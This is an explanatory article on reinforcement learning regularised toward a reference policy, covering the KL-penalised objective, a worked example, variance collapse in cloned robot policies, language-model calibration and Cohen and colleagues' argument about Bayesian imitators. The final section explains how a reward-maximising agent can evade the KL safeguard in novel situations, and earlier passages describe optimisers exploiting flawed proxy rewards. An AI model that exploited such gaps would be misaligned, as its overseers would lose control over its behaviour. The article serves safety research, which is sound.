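# How policies regularised toward a reference policy behave where the reference is uninformative

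## What is a reference policy, and when does it say little?

Regularisation toward a reference policy is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score for its actions. The designers choose a pattern of behaviour in advance, called the reference policy, which is often an imitation of what people do. They then subtract a penalty from the agent's score that grows as the agent departs from the reference. Chatbot developers use this technique when they train a language model on human preferences. The reference is an earlier version of the same model, and the penalty keeps the new version's text close to it while the score rewards replies that people rate highly. In robotics, the reference often comes from recordings of an expert performing the task.

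Levine (2018) sets out the standard vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. A state, s, is the situation the agent faces at one moment, and an action, a, is something it can do there. A reward function, r(s,a), assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next word or word fragment, though many papers simplify by treating a whole reply as one action.

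A reference policy, π0, is a policy that the designers hold fixed during training. For language models, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow requests, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

Designers want a reference because they usually have only a proxy reward, which partly matches what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a second network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, and a strong optimiser can find and exploit its errors. The symptoms Lambert lists are repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in wildly wrong answers.

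Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, summarise the safeguard of regularising toward a reference policy as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", where "I" is a trusted policy such as a careful human. They argue that the safeguard becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian predictive model of the trusted policy. The difficulty starts with the difference between the demonstrator and its imitator, which outputs probabilities in every state, including states for which it has no evidence.

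### The objective and its solution

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a state s it is

KL(π||π0) = Σ π(a|s) · log[π(a|s) / π0(a|s)],

with the sum running over the actions. This is the average, over the agent's own actions, of the logarithm of how much more probable each action is under the agent than under the reference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An agent that always takes an action to which the reference gives probability one half incurs 0.69 nats (one bit), and an agent that always takes a one-in-a-thousand action incurs 6.9. An action that the agent never takes adds nothing.

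Training then maximises

E[r(s,a)] − β · KL(π||π0),

where E denotes the average over the agent's actions and β is the penalty weight. The weight works as a price: each nat of divergence has to bring in at least β of extra reward to be worthwhile.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models automatically raised β when the measured divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below the target. Later recipes mostly used a small fixed value. Most RLHF implementations still include the penalty as of 2026, but Lambert reports that several recent reasoning and agent models, including GLM-5 and the Kimi K2 to K3 series, were trained without it.

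The objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives it in a few lines. That 2026 paper fixes the state, adds a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiates with respect to the probability of each action, and sets the result to zero:

r(s,a) − β · (log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(a|s) = log π0(a|s) + r(s,a)/β + a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiating both sides shows that the best policy gives each action its reference probability times exp(r(s,a)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

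Where actions have later consequences, the same form holds at each step with Q(s,a) in place of the immediate reward, as *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows:

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β).

Here Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards, minus the expected later penalties. In a one-step problem, Q is the reward. In longer problems, a series of actions that each incur only a small penalty can lead the agent into states the reference policy has never visited.

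Comparing two actions, a and b, removes the constant and leaves a rule about log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = log[π0(a|s)/π0(b|s)] + [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]/β.

The agent's log-odds between two actions are the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. They also conclude that if two actions earn the same reward, training keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference, whatever the value of β.

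The multiplication also limits how far the agent can move from the reference. An action with reference probability zero stays impossible, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. For other actions, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the ratio between the optimal policy and the reference is bounded. If the best action is worth R more than the worst, no action can become more than exp(R/β) times as probable as under the reference. For R = 3 and β = 1, this limit is about 20. If the reference actually takes a disastrous action only once in a million tries, the optimal policy would take it at most about once in 50,000.

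A uniform reference removes that protection for particular actions. The penalty splits into two parts:

−β · KL(π||π0) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π0(a|s)],

where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. If π0 gives each of n actions the probability 1/n, the last term equals −β · log n whatever the agent does, and a constant cannot influence the choice of policy. What remains is the reward plus an entropy bonus. This is, up to that constant, the objective of Soft Actor–Critic, an algorithm for continuous control, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, note. The bonus favours variety without favouring any action over another, so it carries no information about what a trusted human would have done. Levine makes the converse observation that a non-uniform reference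 can be folded into the reward. In the notation here, π0 acts as an extra reward of β · log π0(a|s), and where π0 is flat the extra reward is flat too.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the closed form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. The evidence therefore determines the posterior when the prior is flat, but must be strong to shift a sharp prior. Bayes' rule uses the prior in the same way whether or not it is well founded.

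All of this describes the optimum, which a real network may not reach. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent the target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in such cases a small β drives the network toward a few outputs, with much less variety than the formula would give.

### A worked example with four actions

Suppose a single state has four actions, A to D, and β = 1. The proxy reward is 3 for D and 0 for the others. The reference gives A a probability of 0.997 and each of the others 0.001. The reward multiplies D's probability by exp(3), about 20.1, which raises it from 0.001 to 0.0201. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the agent picks D about 2% of the time. The table compares this reference with a uniform one and with one that concentrates on B, a harmful action in this example.

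| Reference policy | Agent picks A | Agent picks B | Agent picks C | Agent picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 on A, 0.001 on each other action | 97.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 on each action | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 87.0% |
| 0.997 on B, 0.001 on each other action | 0.1% | 97.8% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The reward function and β are the same in every row. Under the uniform reference, always choosing D would incur a penalty of 1.4 nats, well below the 3 units of reward it earns. Under the reference that favours A, the penalty would be 6.9 nats, so D would need a reward of about 6.9 for the agent to choose it as often as A. Lowering β also makes the agent choose D more often. At β = 0.25, it picks D more than 99% of the time even when the reference puts 0.997 on A.

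In the top row, the penalty keeps the policy from choosing D, which the uniform reference would have allowed. This is useful if D exploits a flaw in the proxy reward, but harmful if D is a real improvement that the demonstrators never thought of.

In the bottom row, the agent picks B about 98% of the time solely because of the reference, since the reward function gives B nothing. Lowering β only moves probability toward D. It does not move probability from B to the harmless A, because the two have equal rewards and their ratio stays at 997 to 1. Even if the designers deduct 3 from the reward for B, an amount equal to D's reward, the agent still picks B about 69% of the time.

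The 87% figure depends on there being few actions. If the reference is uniform over 1,000 actions and only one has a reward of 3, that action starts with probability 0.001 and the agent picks it 2% of the time, as in the top row. A uniform reference over many actions does little to restrain the agent when the reward favours many of them. If 250 of the 1,000 have a reward of 3, the agent picks one of those 250 about 87% of the time. The second case is more realistic for language models, since many different sentences can carry out the same bad plan.

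### Three cases that "uninformative" runs together

We can call a reference policy uninformative in any state about which it lacks evidence. The agent's behaviour there depends on what the reference outputs without evidence, and on whether training ever visited the state.

A diffuse reference spreads its probability over many actions. The penalty still applies, but the reference's log-odds between actions are close to zero, so differences in reward decide between them. The reward can fairly be said to dominate, at least once these differences are large compared with β. The reference may be diffuse because the demonstrators acted in many acceptable ways, or because the imitator cannot predict what they would have done. The penalty depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same in both cases. The danger depends on how often imitators become diffuse in unfamiliar states and whether the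 proxy reward then favours bad actions.

A reference policy is confidently wrong when it concentrates its probability on a poor action in a state for which it has no evidence. The penalty then pulls the agent strongly toward that action, so it is wrong to predict that reward will take over. The effect can be extreme for the bell-shaped (Gaussian) policies common in robotics. Rudner and colleagues explain that the divergence contains the squared distance between the two policies' average actions, divided by twice the variance of the reference. A tenfold cut in the reference's standard deviation therefore raises that term a hundredfold. They also found that neural-network references can narrow in this way far from the demonstrations. The relevant evidence is a state-by-state comparison of the reference's confidence with its accuracy outside its training data.

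An unpenalised input is one that never occurred in the agent's regularised training. In Lambert's formula, the training objective is an average over a collection of prompts and the replies the model generates to them. Training therefore computes neither a penalty nor a reward for a prompt outside that collection, so it does not follow that the reward dominates there. By contrast, training with β = 0 still uses the reward and omits only the penalty.

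The closed form gives the best policy only for states that the objective covers. On other inputs, the agent's behaviour depends on how weight changes made for the covered states carry over. Training typically starts the agent as a copy of the reference, so it may still behave much as the reference would, or it may apply a habit that the reward taught it elsewhere. Finding out which happens requires testing trained models on inputs held out from training, because inspecting π0 alone is not enough.

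Suppose a chatbot trained with a KL penalty behaves badly on a strange prompt, and its developers triple β and retrain it. If the prompt was in the training set, the effect depends on the reference. If the reference was diffuse there, the change helps somewhat. In the four-action example, D falls from 87% to about 48%, and the agent spreads its remaining choices evenly over A, B and C, including the harmful one. If the reference was confidently wrong, the change makes matters worse, and B rises from about 98% to more than 99%. If the prompt was not in the training set, a larger β can affect the behaviour only indirectly, through what the network learns on other prompts, and the formula does not predict even the direction of the change.

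## What does a learned reference policy output in states it has not seen?

Most reference policies are neural networks fitted to examples of behaviour. The examples determine the network's probabilities in the states they cover, but in other states the probabilities are a by-product of the architecture and the training procedure. An ideal Bayesian imitator would grow less certain as its evidence ran out, but trained networks are not guaranteed to, and measured results differ. In robot-control tasks, networks became more certain away from the demonstrations, which can make a reference confidently wrong. In image and text tasks, they became less certain on strange inputs, which makes a reference diffuse, and they drifted toward one fixed prediction.

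### Variance collapse in robot control

Rudner and colleagues studied reference policies trained by behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to an expert's recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning. For each state s, a network outputs the mean μ0(s) and variance σ0²(s) of a Gaussian over actions. The network is trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. In states where the expert always does nearly the same thing, the likelihood rises as σ0 shrinks, which is appropriate. But the likelihood is a sum over recorded states only, so no term in it increases with σ0 in a state the expert never visited.

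In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated five-fingered hand has to unlatch and open a door. The state consists of 39 numbers, and the training data are 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. In a plot over the two directions of greatest variation in the state space, the cloned policy's predicted variance was small along the expert's trajectories and nearly zero elsewhere, where it kept falling as training went on. Given a goal it had not seen, the cloned policy produced a confident but incorrect trajectory.

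The full divergence between two one-dimensional Gaussians shows what such a reference does to the penalty. With μ and σ for the agent's mean and standard deviation, it is

KL(π||π0) = log(σ0/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ0)²]/(2σ0²) − 1/2.

If the agent and the reference have the same variance σ0² and their mean actions differ by 0.3, cutting σ0² from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the divergence from 4.5 to 45 nats. A narrower reference also increases the penalty for exploration. If the agent keeps a variance of 0.01 while the reference has a variance of 0.001, the divergence is about 3.3 nats even when their means are equal.

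Training follows the gradient, so what matters is how steeply the penalty changes as the agent's action changes. The logarithm of the reference's density contains the term −(a − μ0)²/(2σ0²). Differentiating it with respect to the action gives

∂ log π0(a|s)/∂a = −(a − μ0)/σ0².

At a fixed distance from the reference's mean μ0, this slope grows as 1/σ0². At a distance of 0.3, its size before multiplication by β is 30 when the variance is 0.01 and 300 when it is 0.001. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient of the agent's training loss grows without limit as σ0² approaches zero. The part of the gradient that comes from the reward does not grow with it, so the pull toward μ0 can override what the agent has learned about the task, even in states where μ0 is a bad guess.

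The closed form from the previous section also implies that the reward shifts the optimal policy less when the reference has lower variance. If Q rises by g for each unit of action, multiplying a Gaussian reference with variance σ0² by exp(Q/β) shifts its mean by g·σ0²/β. With g = 10 and β = 1, the shift is 0.1 for a variance of 0.01 and 0.01 for a variance of 0.001.

To isolate the effect of variance, one experiment used a reference whose mean actions earned 60% of the optimal performance and fixed its variance at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the KL term and the gradients grew sharply, training became unstable, and returns collapsed or stayed low. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow in the gradients. Because the experiment reduced the variance everywhere, including on the demonstrations, it shows that a narrow reference does damage but not whether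 the damage arises in unfamiliar states. A later experiment on the door task comes closer to showing where it arises.

### The Gaussian-process remedy

Rudner and colleagues replaced the cloned network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action at a new state from its similarity to the demonstrated ones. A function called a kernel, k(s,s′), sets how strongly the actions at two states should correlate. If S is the set of demonstrated states, the standard formula for the predicted variance at a new state is

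σ0²(s) = k(s,s) − k(s,S) · k(S,S)⁻¹ · k(S,s).

The term k(s,s) is the variance before the model has any data, and the subtracted term is how much the demonstrations reduce it. If the kernel decays with distance, k(s,S) approaches zero far from the demonstrations, so the reduction disappears and the variance returns to k(s,s). The reference policy therefore imitates the demonstrations closely near them and becomes diffuse far from them.

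In the door task, several references had the same mean actions, taken from the Gaussian process, and differed only in their variances. A policy that follows those means succeeds about 80% of the time. Agents whose references had overconfident variances from neural networks did far worse than that, reaching at most 20% success and later deteriorating. With the Gaussian-process variance, the agent reached nearly 100%. The difference between the agents must therefore come from the variances.

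Simpler fixes did not reliably keep the variance high on unseen states. Adding an entropy bonus to the cloning loss, which rewards a wide spread, lessened the collapse, but the variance remained higher near the demonstrations than on unseen states. A penalty on large weights did not solve the problem either. Ensembles, which pool several separately trained networks, kept the variance up in some unfamiliar regions and lost it in others. All the cloned and ensemble references already had a variance floor of about 0.01, so the training failures occurred despite it. A floor stops the penalty from exploding, but it leaves the reference about as narrow in an unfamiliar state as in a familiar one, and the penalty still pulls the agent toward a poor mean.

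Neural-network variances failed less severely on a simulated running task with 15 demonstrations. Ensembles and dropout networks (which estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off units) were competitive with the Gaussian process there, though the Gaussian process still had the highest return. The gap widened when the authors cut the data to a single demonstration of 1,000 steps, because the Gaussian process did as well with one demonstration as with 15. Lack of data therefore seems to be part of what makes neural-network variances unreliable.

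A Gaussian process takes longer to train than a single network, at about 47 seconds per epoch compared with 12 on 15,000 data points. It also needs a kernel whose measure of distance suits the task, and the experiments used different kernels for locomotion and for the hand. They covered only control tasks with compact states. A language model would need a measure of distance between prompts that tracks whether a person's behaviour on one is evidence about their behaviour on the other, which is much harder to define than a distance between joint angles.

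### Reversion to the best constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report nearly the opposite pattern. They compare a network's output on unfamiliar inputs with what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

f* = argmin over f of (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ),

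where the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, f* is the frequency of each label in the training data. With squared error, it is the average label. For a network that outputs a Gaussian, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels together. Applied to an imitator that chooses among discrete actions, f* would be the overall frequency of each of the demonstrator's actions, whatever the state.

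The experiments cover eight datasets and three losses (cross-entropy, squared error and Gaussian likelihood). They used convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for product reviews. The test sets included corrupted photographs, drawings of familiar objects, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by other customers. A separate simple classifier, trained to distinguish each test set from the training data, measured how unfamiliar that set was. The score was the classifier's average confidence, which runs from 0.5, when it cannot distinguish the two, to 1. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to f* with all three losses.

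The most relevant result for variance collapse comes from the networks with a Gaussian output. When Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, the predicted variance rose instead of collapsing. This also counts against the simpler idea that unfamiliar inputs merely shrink a network's outputs toward zero.

They explain the pattern by how signals shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds biases, which are the same for every input. Features from training inputs lie mostly along the few directions to which the next weight matrix responds strongly. Features from unfamiliar inputs align less well with those directions, so the product is smaller, and the loss compounds from layer to layer until the biases dominate in the last layers. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, leaving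 only the biases, the output closely matched f*. They also prove, for a simplified class of deep networks, that training drives each weight matrix toward a single dominant direction, so that features outside it shrink.

Some unfamiliar inputs move predictions away from f* instead of toward it. Adversarial digits, which an attacker computes to mislead a network, produced larger features than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from f*. The same happened with some inputs to a network that predicts a person's age from a photograph. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, its predictions reverted toward f* as expected. When they added impulse noise to the same faces, the network predicted higher ages, further from f*. They suspect that it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Reversion thus fails when an unfamiliar input happens to activate the features a network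 relies on.

Even when a reference reverts to its demonstrators' overall action frequencies in unfamiliar states, it is diffuse only if those frequencies are spread across many actions. Suppose a driving imitator learned from demonstrators who went straight in 95% of recorded moments and braked in 1%. If it reverts completely in front of an unfamiliar obstacle, it gives those same probabilities there. An agent that always brakes in that state has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, while one that always drives on has a divergence of 0.05 nats. The reference is confidently wrong because the demonstrators' most common action is a bad one in this state.

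Kang and colleagues use this dependence on the constant in a task where an agent either classifies an image, for a reward of +1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstains for 0. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5. A network that predicts rewards therefore reverts to −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the agent abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier, for which "abstain" was never a correct label, almost never abstained. Like the standard classifier, an imitator learns from the actions themselves, so if it reverts, it will become cautious in unfamiliar states only if the demonstrators were often cautious. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning to future work, so this prediction is untested.

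### Why the two findings might disagree

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that networks can diverge or converge to a constant outside their training data, depending on the setting. Their main example of divergence is a small network that learns f(x) = x² on inputs from −3 to 3. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, the network computes a function made of straight segments. Above x = 3 it extends the last segment indefinitely, along roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it outputs about 27 instead of 36. Networks with GELU units, a smoother alternative common in transformers, also diverged on both sides of the training range in 14 of 15 runs.

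Rocha and colleagues expect divergence in regression networks with low-dimensional inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers (which rescale the features inside a network). They expect convergence when the inputs are high-dimensional, normalisation bounds the features, or the output layer is a softmax, which turns its inputs into probabilities.

| Experiment | Size of input | Type of unfamiliar input | Behaviour away from the data |
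|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian imitator, door task | 39 numbers | States off the expert's trajectories | Variance falls to nearly zero |
| Gaussian networks on images | Hundreds to thousands of pixel values | Rotation and noise | Variance rises toward that of all training labels |
| Small network fitted to x² | One number | Values outside the training interval | Output grows in a straight line (ReLU, GELU) |

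Neither the loss nor the unbounded output can explain the disagreement alone. Maximum likelihood for a Gaussian is the same objective as the Gaussian loss that Kang and colleagues used, and both sets of networks had an unbounded output, yet the variance fell in one case and rose in the other. Normalisation also seems an unlikely explanation. Kang and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated their analysis of the layers on digits and photographs without normalisation, with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation.

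Input dimension remains a plausible explanation, but none of the three papers varies it while holding everything else fixed. A network with low-dimensional input could well produce variance collapse by extending its last straight segment beyond the data. If the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, as many implementations do, and that segment slopes downward, the variance shrinks exponentially with distance. This conjecture is incomplete because the segment could just as well slope upward, so it doesn't explain why Rudner and colleagues saw collapse in several tasks.

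The kind of shift may matter too. The plots of variance collapse follow the main directions of variation in the state space, and a network that controls a hand has to respond to those directions. A state far out along one of them might therefore produce larger features, as the adversarial digits did, while blur and rotation would produce features that have little effect on the later layers. The amount of data may also matter, since the door task supplied only 5,000 closely related points. One could test both conjectures by training Gaussian imitators on the same task, once from joint positions and once from camera images, and mapping the predicted variance in the same unfamiliar states.

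Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but this offers limited protection because the log-odds between two classes can still grow linearly far from the training data. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier proofs that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident there. Kang and colleagues report averages over whole test sets, and an average can move toward f* while the model still gives confident wrong answers on a minority of inputs. Those inputs may matter more than the average for a reference policy.

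### Language models when the context is uninformative

On Rocha and colleagues' account, language models should revert to a constant output in states they have not seen, because they have high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and a softmax output. That constant would be the unigram distribution, which is the frequency of each token (a word or word fragment) in the training text. Language models are trained with cross-entropy to predict the next token, and the unigram distribution is the best prediction that ignores the context.

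Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, find this fallback inside Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. A single direction in the matrix that converts a model's last internal state into token scores encodes the unigram distribution. Measuring how far the internal state points along this direction splits each prediction into two factors:

p(w|context) ∝ p_unigram(w)^λ · L(w).

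L(w) is the context's contribution to token w, and the exponent λ measures how much the model relies on raw frequency. At λ = 1 the frequencies have their full effect, at λ = 0 they have none, and below 0 the model suppresses common tokens.

The authors gave a model prompts that were identical except for an opening phrase, which ranged from "In the Louvre" to "In this world". The vaguer the phrase, the higher λ was. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when the authors shuffled the tokens. When they spliced two articles together, λ jumped at the join and then declined again. Larger models generally relied less on frequency, and for Llama-3.1-70B λ became negative late in the passages.

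Earlier results in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) are consistent with this. Pythia 410M's predictions were closer to the token frequencies when their entropy was higher. The paper also identifies individual neurons that regulate confidence. Some of these, called entropy neurons, rescale all the token scores together, which changes how flat the distribution is but barely changes which token ranks first. In repetitive passages, where a model could easily become too sure that the repetition will continue, these neurons raised the entropy. Language models thus learn some mechanisms for moderating their confidence, which the cloned robot policies seem to lack.

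When a reference has fallen back on token frequencies, a KL penalty toward it favours common tokens. Always choosing a token that makes up one in 25 of all tokens incurs 3.2 nats, while always choosing a one-in-a-million token incurs 13.8. The penalty would push the agent toward commas and common words regardless of what a careful person would do. Liu and colleagues give a small example from ordinary text, a word problem about sharing cookies. A small Llama model gave 16% probability to "invited", the continuation that leads to the right answer, but ranked a comma higher. Reducing λ by 35% throughout removed about 14% of the model's errors on such problems. Nine models of various sizes all improved at their best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant.

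These experiments use vague, short or scrambled contexts, but an agent in an unprecedented situation may have a long, coherent and detailed one. Grammar, topic and earlier wording then make most of the next tokens easy to predict, even if the model has no evidence about the decision at hand. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that, in ordinary text, the share of positions where models predict the next token with near certainty grows with context length. Low entropy per token is therefore weak evidence that a reference can predict what its demonstrators would have done.

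The same paper compares a model's entropy with its code length, a comparison that would suit unfamiliar text well. Code length is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and entropy is the average code length expected under the model's own predictions. If the model is well calibrated, the two should agree on average. Qwen3's entropy was systematically lower than its code length, so the model was overconfident even on ordinary text.

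### Unfamiliar questions and overconfident answers

The most relevant experiments for instruction-tuned references use questions whose answers the model does not know. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured how badly the pretrained model Llama 2 7B did on each question. They then fine-tuned copies of it that differed only in the answers attached to the questions it had found hard.

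One copy of a model learned from hard multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. As the test questions became less familiar, its predictions approached 25% for each letter. Another copy learned from hard questions whose target answers were half B and half C, and its predictions on unfamiliar questions approached 50% for each of those two letters. Each copy had learned a blind guess that matched the mix of answers in its hard examples, and it fell back on that guess when it didn't know the answer. Image classifiers show a similar reversion, but here the constant comes only from the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data.

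On free-form trivia questions, the fallback could be either a fabricated answer or an admission of ignorance, depending on the training labels. One copy of the model, trained on the true answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second, trained to answer "I don't know" to the hard questions, abstained more often as familiarity fell. A third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned at random, and its abstention rate did not change with familiarity. Abstention on unfamiliar questions therefore depended less on the number of "I don't know" labels than on whether they were attached to questions the model could not answer.

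Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of fallback. The model received a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess on a four-option question earned −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed if the reward for abstaining was also −3 and abstained if it was 0. So when the reference is an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, the reward it was trained on will have shaped its behaviour on unfamiliar questions.

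The same base model can therefore yield a diffuse or a concentrated reference, depending on how a limited set of examples is labelled. Even a concentrated reference may be harmless if it concentrates on "I don't know". The test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so these results apply to unfamiliar content in a familiar format. Reward models, which supply the proxy reward, behaved similarly in these experiments. Their scores for unfamiliar inputs drifted toward those of their own hard examples, so in an unfamiliar state both the reference and the proxy reward may be defaults unsupported by evidence.

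Other papers measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. Adding the models' usual chat format brought the total increase in calibration error to 15.8%. This matters here because the usual reference for RLHF is the instruction-tuned model in its chat format.

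*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also finds overconfidence after instruction tuning, on a broad test of knowledge. It suggests distribution shift as the cause, since fine-tuning calibrates the model on the fine-tuning data and the test questions come from elsewhere, but it assumes this shift without measuring it. It also finds that label smoothing, which trains the model toward slightly less extreme probabilities, reduces the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers could apply label smoothing to a reference policy before using it, but the paper tested the method on exam questions, not on conduct in new situations.

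*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests ways of estimating whether a reasoning model's answer is correct, and deliberately changes the language or subject between calibration and testing. When the language changed, raw token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.14, against 0.08 for the proposed method. One variant, BASC-TP, did well on data like its calibration set but was worse than raw token probabilities when calibrated on one mathematical dataset and tested on another. A correction may therefore fail in the unfamiliar states where a designer wants it. However, the shift in these tests is relative to the calibration data, so the questions may still have been familiar to the underlying model.

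None of these papers directly measures how a language model's next-token probabilities change as situations become less familiar. To test this for a reference policy, we would need the exact checkpoint that serves as π0, a set of contexts graded by their distance from its training data, and records of what the trusted people did in them. If the entropy of π0 rose with distance as fast as the code length of the recorded actions, the reference would be diffuse where it should be, but if only the code length rose, it would be confidently wrong. The test should also score the decisive tokens separately, because a long reply contains hundreds of predictable words and perhaps one "yes" or "no" that determines what the agent does.

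## Why can a reward optimiser take control where an imitator is unsure?

Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL penalty toward an ideal Bayesian imitator can leave a reward-maximising agent almost unconstrained in a new situation, even if the people being imitated would never act as the agent does. An imitator with little evidence has to assign some probability to many behaviours, including ones its demonstrators would refuse. The agent can pick one of these behaviours and follow it with certainty, and the total KL penalty stays fixed however long it continues.

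### The gap between the imitator and the demonstrator

The designers want the agent π to stay close to the trusted demonstrator's policy τ, but they can penalise only its divergence from the imitator, KL(π||π0). This penalty is not enough, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. The agent can be far from the demonstrator even when it is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the demonstrator.

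Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show that an agent can be close in KL divergence to an imitator of a trusted policy without being close to the trusted policy itself. Suppose the trusted policy τ never plays heads, the imitator π0 plays heads 0.5% of the time, and the agent π copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(τ||π0) is about 0.005 nats and KL(π||π0) is zero, but KL(π||τ) is infinite, because the agent sometimes plays heads and the trusted policy never does. Their Proposition 1 states that KL(π||τ) can be infinite however small the other two divergences are.

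The direction of the divergence matters because of how imitators learn. Training scores the imitator π0 on actions that the demonstrator τ took, so it makes KL(τ||π0) small. An imitator scores very badly if it gives almost no probability to an action the demonstrator often takes. If it gives 0.1% to a disaster the demonstrator would never cause, it loses only 0.001 nats, because it has slightly less probability left for everything else. An agent that always causes the disaster then has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator. If the demonstrator would instead cause the disaster once in a billion tries, the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is 20.7 nats.

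More recordings reduce this stray probability in the states they cover, so Proposition 1 does not rule out that a large enough dataset would close the gap. The paper's main theorem explains why it might not.

### How a Bayesian imitator predicts

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis ν is a complete policy, which gives a probability to every action after every possible history. The imitator assigns each hypothesis a prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to one. After observing a history h, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the actions in h, and rescales. Its prediction is the weighted average

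π0(a|h) = Σ w(ν|h) · ν(a|h).

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. By the same argument, π0 gives any sequence of future actions at least w(ν|h) times the probability that ν gives it. So if an agent behaves exactly as ν predicts for the rest of its existence, its total divergence from the imitator is at most log(1/w(ν|h)).

This inequality is why Bayesian imitation works well. If the true demonstrator is on the list, the imitator's total error in predicting it is at most log(1/w(τ)), however long the demonstrator acts. But the inequality also holds for every other hypothesis on the list.

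Suppose an imitator learns from recordings of a power plant operator and considers only two hypotheses. One, with a weight of 0.999, is that the operator always follows the manual, which never calls for pulling a certain lever. The other, with a weight of 0.001, is that the operator follows the manual until a red light comes on and then pulls the lever every minute. The light stays off through a million minutes of recordings. Both hypotheses predict those minutes equally well, so their weights do not change.

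When the light finally comes on, the imitator gives the lever a probability of 0.1%, so an agent that pulls it incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. The imitator then treats that pull as the operator's, rules out the manual-following hypothesis, and predicts the next pull with certainty. Later pulls therefore add no further penalty, even if there are a thousand of them.

### Measuring simplicity by program length

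The example depends on the weight of 0.001, which was an arbitrary choice. To get a general result, Cohen and colleagues use a prior that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the policies that a computer program can express, and the weight of each program is

w(program) = 2^(−length in bits).

A program ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. For the weights to sum to one, the programming language must mark where each program ends, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. Prediction with this prior is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can do it exactly, because it would have to run every program, including those that never finish. But a computer can approach its predictions by running for longer and longer.

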